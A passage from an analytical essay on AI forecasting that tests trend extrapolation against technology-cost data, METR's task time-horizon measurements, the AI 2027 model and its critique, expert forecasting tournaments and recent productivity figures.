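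For AI, she would register the weights, AI's score on each predictor, the rules for assigning those scores, and the exact version of the historical data. She would also have to define the outcome and say who decides whether it has happened. The same document should include the baselines and the scoring rule. For the ten years to the end of 2036, the baselines could be the 12 percent from Laplace's rule and the zero from "no change", and the scoring rule could be the Brier score. Like Ebanks and colleagues, she could register one version based only on history and another that includes current information about AI.

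Registering a forecast prevents later adjustments but doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome, so an analyst should also forecast quantities that will be known sooner. Roodman's fitted curve implies that the world economy will be growing by about 19 percent a year in 2035, while constant growth at the average rate since 2000 implies 3.7 percent. Comparing actual growth with both forecasts each year before then would show which is closer, long before anyone agrees on whether AI has transformed the world. If she is using the equation for the five technologies, she could forecast how fast the price of AI will fall and how many firms will reorganise around it by 2030. If those forecasts fail, she will know that the numbers she entered for AI were wrong, whether or not the equation's weights are right.

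If a model's typical error is half the baseline's, about seven independent outcomes are usually enough to show the difference. Yearly growth figures are not independent, because a boom or a recession lasts for several years, so seven of them provide less evidence than seven independent outcomes. The model must also make predictions about the outcomes used to test it, so growth in the early 2030s can test Roodman's curve but not Hanson's prediction of a new growth mode. Even a model that forecasts prices well can be wrong about the economic effects of cheap AI.

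Finally, she can publish the forecasts of every model that did about as well in the tests, as Rametta and Hare recommend, next to the usual prediction interval for each. Based on the five technologies, the forecast time from AI's first practical use to broad productivity gains is 5 years with the fitted equation, 0 with price alone, 27.5 with equal weights and 12 with the latest lag. The forward test includes only two technologies, so she has no good reason to drop any of the four models.

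## Do forecasts of technology and of AI beat simple extrapolation?

Researchers who forecast technology costs can test their models on much more than a handful of past transitions. They have yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and can make thousands of rolling-origin forecasts.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast costs?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a model that is barely more than a trend line:

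log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The analyst forecasts by averaging the last m yearly changes and assuming that the cost will keep changing at that rate from its latest value. In this model, a cost pushed up by a shock stays above its earlier trend until another shock lowers it, whereas a line fitted through all the data treats the increase as temporary.

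For each technology and each past year, Farmer and Lafond used only the previous six years of costs (five yearly changes) and forecast every later year, up to twenty years ahead. That gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the log cost τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The two are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the trend adds more error than the shocks do. For a K of 0.1, similar to the values for many chemicals in the data, the formula gives these typical misses.

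| Years ahead | Typical miss, trend from 5 yearly changes | Typical miss, trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.12 | Factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because a technology's cost tends to move the same way in neighbouring years. Once Farmer and Lafond added one number to allow for this, the model matched the spread of the errors well. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the check was not fully out-of-sample, but one number is unlikely to overfit 6,391 forecasts by much. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes.

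Even a well-tested range can be very wide. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. With Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the formula gives a median forecast of 15 cents for 2030 and a 95 percent interval from 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Whether the trend beats "no change" depends on how strong it is compared with the noise. The expected squared errors are

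- no change: μ²τ² + K²τ
- trend: K²τ + K²τ²/m

The trend wins if μ² is larger than K²/m, however far ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes, the yearly trend therefore has to be at least 0.45 times K. It is about 2.1 times K for transistors and 0.67 for solar panels, but only 0.25 for primary aluminium, for which "no change" would be the better forecast. (Correlated shocks raise the bar to roughly 0.6.)

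Nearly all of the 53 technologies pass the 0.45 threshold, partly because of how Farmer and Lafond chose them. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear power. For most of the 13, the trend was so weak that a forecast of "no change" would have been hard to beat. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so the test shows how well extrapolation works for technologies whose costs turned out to fall.

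The 53 technologies also provide fewer than 53 independent cases. About three quarters are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records stop at the same time because they come from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis.

### Does a better theory help?

Moore's law, in its general form, is that costs fall at a steady rate over time. Wright's law links costs to experience instead, with costs falling by the same percentage each time total past production doubles. Wright's law sounds like the better theory, because manufacturers learn by making things.

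In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and other cost laws on a very similar set of technologies. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested them again and also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

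The two are hard to separate because production has usually grown exponentially. Wright's law is

cost = constant × (total past production)^(−w)

If total production grows at a constant rate g each year, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a constant rate w × g, where w is the law's exponent. Moore's law also describes a constant rate of decline, so the two laws would give noticeably different forecasts only if production sped up or slowed down sharply. A forecaster using Wright's law would then have to forecast production as well.

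Production is harder to extrapolate than cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar power would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027 if a simple trend continued, though they warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy. A method that forecasts a technology's cost well can therefore fail badly at forecasting its use.

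### Did METR's trend predict 2026?

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives each system a set of software tasks and measures or estimates how long skilled people take to complete them. It then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

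In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best public system, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour. The report also mentioned a possible recent doubling time of three to five months, though, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes, this rested on six data points. Extrapolating from one hour is simple:

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

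Twenty months later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems on new, harder tasks.

| Rule in March 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 27 times too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 3.7 times too low |
| Doubling every 5 months | 16 hours | 1.7 times too low |
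| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | 1.2 times too high |
| Doubling every 3 months | 102 hours | 3.8 times too high |

The four-month rule did very well, and even the seven-month rule was far better than "no change". But an analyst in March 2025 had to choose between them. Had she used the longest record, as the lesson from technology costs suggests, she would have chosen seven months, and her forecast would have been too low by a factor of almost four. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of AI sped up in 2024, at about the time companies released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. After such a break, older data can make a forecast worse. However, a forecaster who always relies on the latest few points will mistake many chance variations for breaks.

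Judgment did slightly better than either trend on one occasion. Early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60 percent interval of 15 to 40. A month later the researcher wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", but the median was only 11 percent below the November figure. A four-month doubling from late 2025 would have given 40 hours by November, and a seven-month doubling about 16.

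### A ruler that changed length

METR measured the two horizons on different tasks, which weakens the comparison. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

METR's estimates can depend heavily on which tasks it uses. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither system had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

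If the November tasks distort the horizon by 55 percent in either direction, the comparable figure would be between 17 and 42 hours. That range is still well above the 7 hours implied by a seven-month doubling time, but it is no longer clear whether a four-month or five-month doubling time was closer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people who did the tasks were systematically faster or slower than typical workers. An error that affects every system equally would not change the doubling time, because it cancels out when we compare two dates. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time would also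 be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Equal steps in the horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised estimates, the best systems' horizon doubled about every six months between early 2023 and early 2025, when they covered most of that easier stretch. It then doubled about every four months on longer tasks, where Fithian's result suggests growth should have been slower. The easier stretch therefore doesn't seem to explain the acceleration, though Fithian's data can't settle this for the tasks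 METR added in November.

### Does a longer horizon mean more useful work?

METR's newer tests suggest that the trend is steepest where a computer can check the answer. When AI systems tried to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Companies can train a system by trial and error on coding and mathematics because they can score each attempt automatically. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

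Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He converted each model's general benchmark score into a METR-style horizon for 80 percent success. The converted horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for real research work and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

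Those ratios depend on Naam's conversion, and he had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. But another test supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading systems real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. So extrapolation has predicted scores on the benchmark quite well, but it has been much less accurate about what the benchmark is meant to represent.

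### The AI 2027 model

METR's trend became the basis for some of the most widely read AI forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group also published a model for estimating when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

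One version of the model extended the time horizon until it was long enough for such a coder, then adjusted the date because AI would speed up its own development along the way. Some of its simulations kept the doubling time constant. In others, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes D months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

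If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the shape of the curve.

| Growth in the time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to a work-month (167 hours) | 33 months | 24 months |
| From 1 hour to a work-year (2,000 hours) | 49 months | 31 months |
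| From 1 second to a work-year | 103 months | 41 months |

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main objections was to this curve. The horizon reaches infinity by a fixed date from any starting point, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. In the last row of the table, AI starts 3,600 times less capable than in the row above, yet the accelerating curve reaches the work-year only ten months later. A model that is supposed to extrapolate from data should be more sensitive to a change that large.

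Titotal also objected that the curve fitted the past badly. When the example is run backwards, the curve reaches a horizon of about two seconds in 2017, but OpenAI released GPT-2, which had that horizon, in 2019. A widely shared graph of the forecast also showed a curve that the model's simulations had not produced.

The broader complaint was that many other curves fit the same dozen or so points but give very different dates. The model's simulations varied the parameters of a few curves, so its range of dates left out most of the uncertainty about which curve was right. Roodman's simulations of economic growth have the same problem.

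Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, replied that titotal had found real mistakes. He corrected them, which moved the forecast somewhat later, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that growth in the horizon must speed up eventually, but it doesn't justify starting the acceleration in 2025 or setting it at 10 percent per doubling, and the forecast date depends on both.

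They also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. Titotal thought people were making life decisions based on numbers that were far less reliable than they appeared, and preferred plans that would work under many possible timelines. Lifland argued that people have to act on some view of the future, and that an explicit model is easier to correct than an unstated guess. The exchange supports his point about correction, since titotal could find the mistakes only because the group had published its code.

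### How the forecasts turned out

By the summer of 2025, AI progress was behind the scenario's predictions. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, forum commenters compared those predictions with GPT-5. The scenario had implied a score of 85 percent on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August, and the best system scored about 75 percent. It had also projected that by the end of the year AI would complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, while GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. When the AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 predictions early in 2026, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By then it had a new model that forecast full automation of coding a few years later than before.

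We can also check the illustrative curve above against METR's latest figure, 27 hours for November 2026. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the curve gives 48 hours, while a constant four-month doubling gives 32, so the added assumption of acceleration made this forecast worse.

The group then changed direction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moving their forecasts for an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

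Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The same conversion gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

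Less than three months earlier, the group's boldest model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. If METR's central estimate is right, the model was badly wrong, this time because it predicted slower progress than occurred. The group acknowledged this and looked for explanations, but reached no firm conclusions.

The group then produced new dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research skill, self-reported productivity and Anthropic's automation of its own work gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The group also kept only those runs of its existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. That procedure is legitimate, but it relies on runs that looked very unlikely in August, and they share the model structure that had made the speed-up a surprise.

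The update also relies on one organisation's judgment about one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether 1.2 or 2.4 would have been a better reading. Over nineteen months the group's dates moved back by years and then forward again. We should expect frequent revisions from people who follow new evidence, but swings this large are a reason to treat any one of the published ranges as too narrow.

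### Did experts do better?

Forecasters who didn't use a formula also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions from subject experts and from superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Four of its AI questions have since resolved, three on benchmark scores and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

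The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while AI experts had given them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the probability of AI achieving a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI achieved one in July 2025. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, only slightly better than the score of 1 for a forecast of zero percent.

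A crude trend would have beaten the forecasts on at least one of the benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 7 percent in March 2021 to 50 percent in June 2022. A straight line through those two points passes 80 percent in the spring of 2023, and AI systems had passed that level by 2024. However, this comparison is made in hindsight, and models like a line through two points usually fail. For the Olympiad, there was no series of scores to extrapolate.

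AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. The four questions are closer to one case than to four, since they all concern the same fast-moving field and anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. The institute also found no relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of existential risk, so we can't use these results to judge whose long-term fears to trust.

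Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will reach expert-level performance. In a survey from April and May, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues give something similar about a 50% chance by the end of 2027. The questions differ, and METR's assessment appeared after the survey, but neither fact explains a gap of twenty years. The experts have a record of underestimating AI, while the AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated it.

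### What has the economy done?

None of these scores tests a model that forecasts economic growth from past transformations. Recent growth is almost no evidence for or against Hanson's modes, but it can already test Roodman's curve. Starting from 2019, the curve implies that world output rises by more than half in six years. Constant growth of 3.7 percent a year, the average since 2000, implies a rise of about a quarter. Output rose by about a fifth, according to the International Monetary Fund's yearly estimates.

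The naive baseline was therefore much closer, although six years that included a pandemic are not a fair test of a model of ten thousand years of history. Still, the model's estimates were already too high between 1990 and 2019, and they have remained too high since.

If AI were starting to transform the economy, the United States would be a likely place to see it first. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but part of the growth is spending on building AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

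Output per hour is a better sign. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that it had risen 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. These figures are consistent with AI never having much effect on productivity, but also with a delayed effect like that of electric motors, which took decades to appear.

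### From benchmarks to a date

AI benchmarks provide many data points, and we have historical data on economic growth, the outcome we care about, but no past case shows how benchmark results translate into growth. To get from a time horizon to a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to decide what length of task AI must handle before the economy changes and how long that change will take.

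Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, its average pace since March 2025.

| Horizon needed | When AI gets there | Broad gains if they follow at once | Broad gains if they take as long as electrification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | October 2027 | 2027 | 2047 to 2067 |
| One work-year | January 2029 | 2029 | 2049 to 2069 |
| Ten work-years | March 2030 | 2030 | 2050 to 2070 |

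Requiring tasks 120 times longer delays the forecast date by about two and a half years, while assuming that businesses adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity delays it by twenty to forty years. METR can reduce the uncertainty about when AI reaches a given time horizon by continuing to add tasks and measure new systems every few months. The uncertainty about what happens after that is much larger, and forecasters can only rely on electricity, steam and a few other cases, or argue that AI won't need people to install it.
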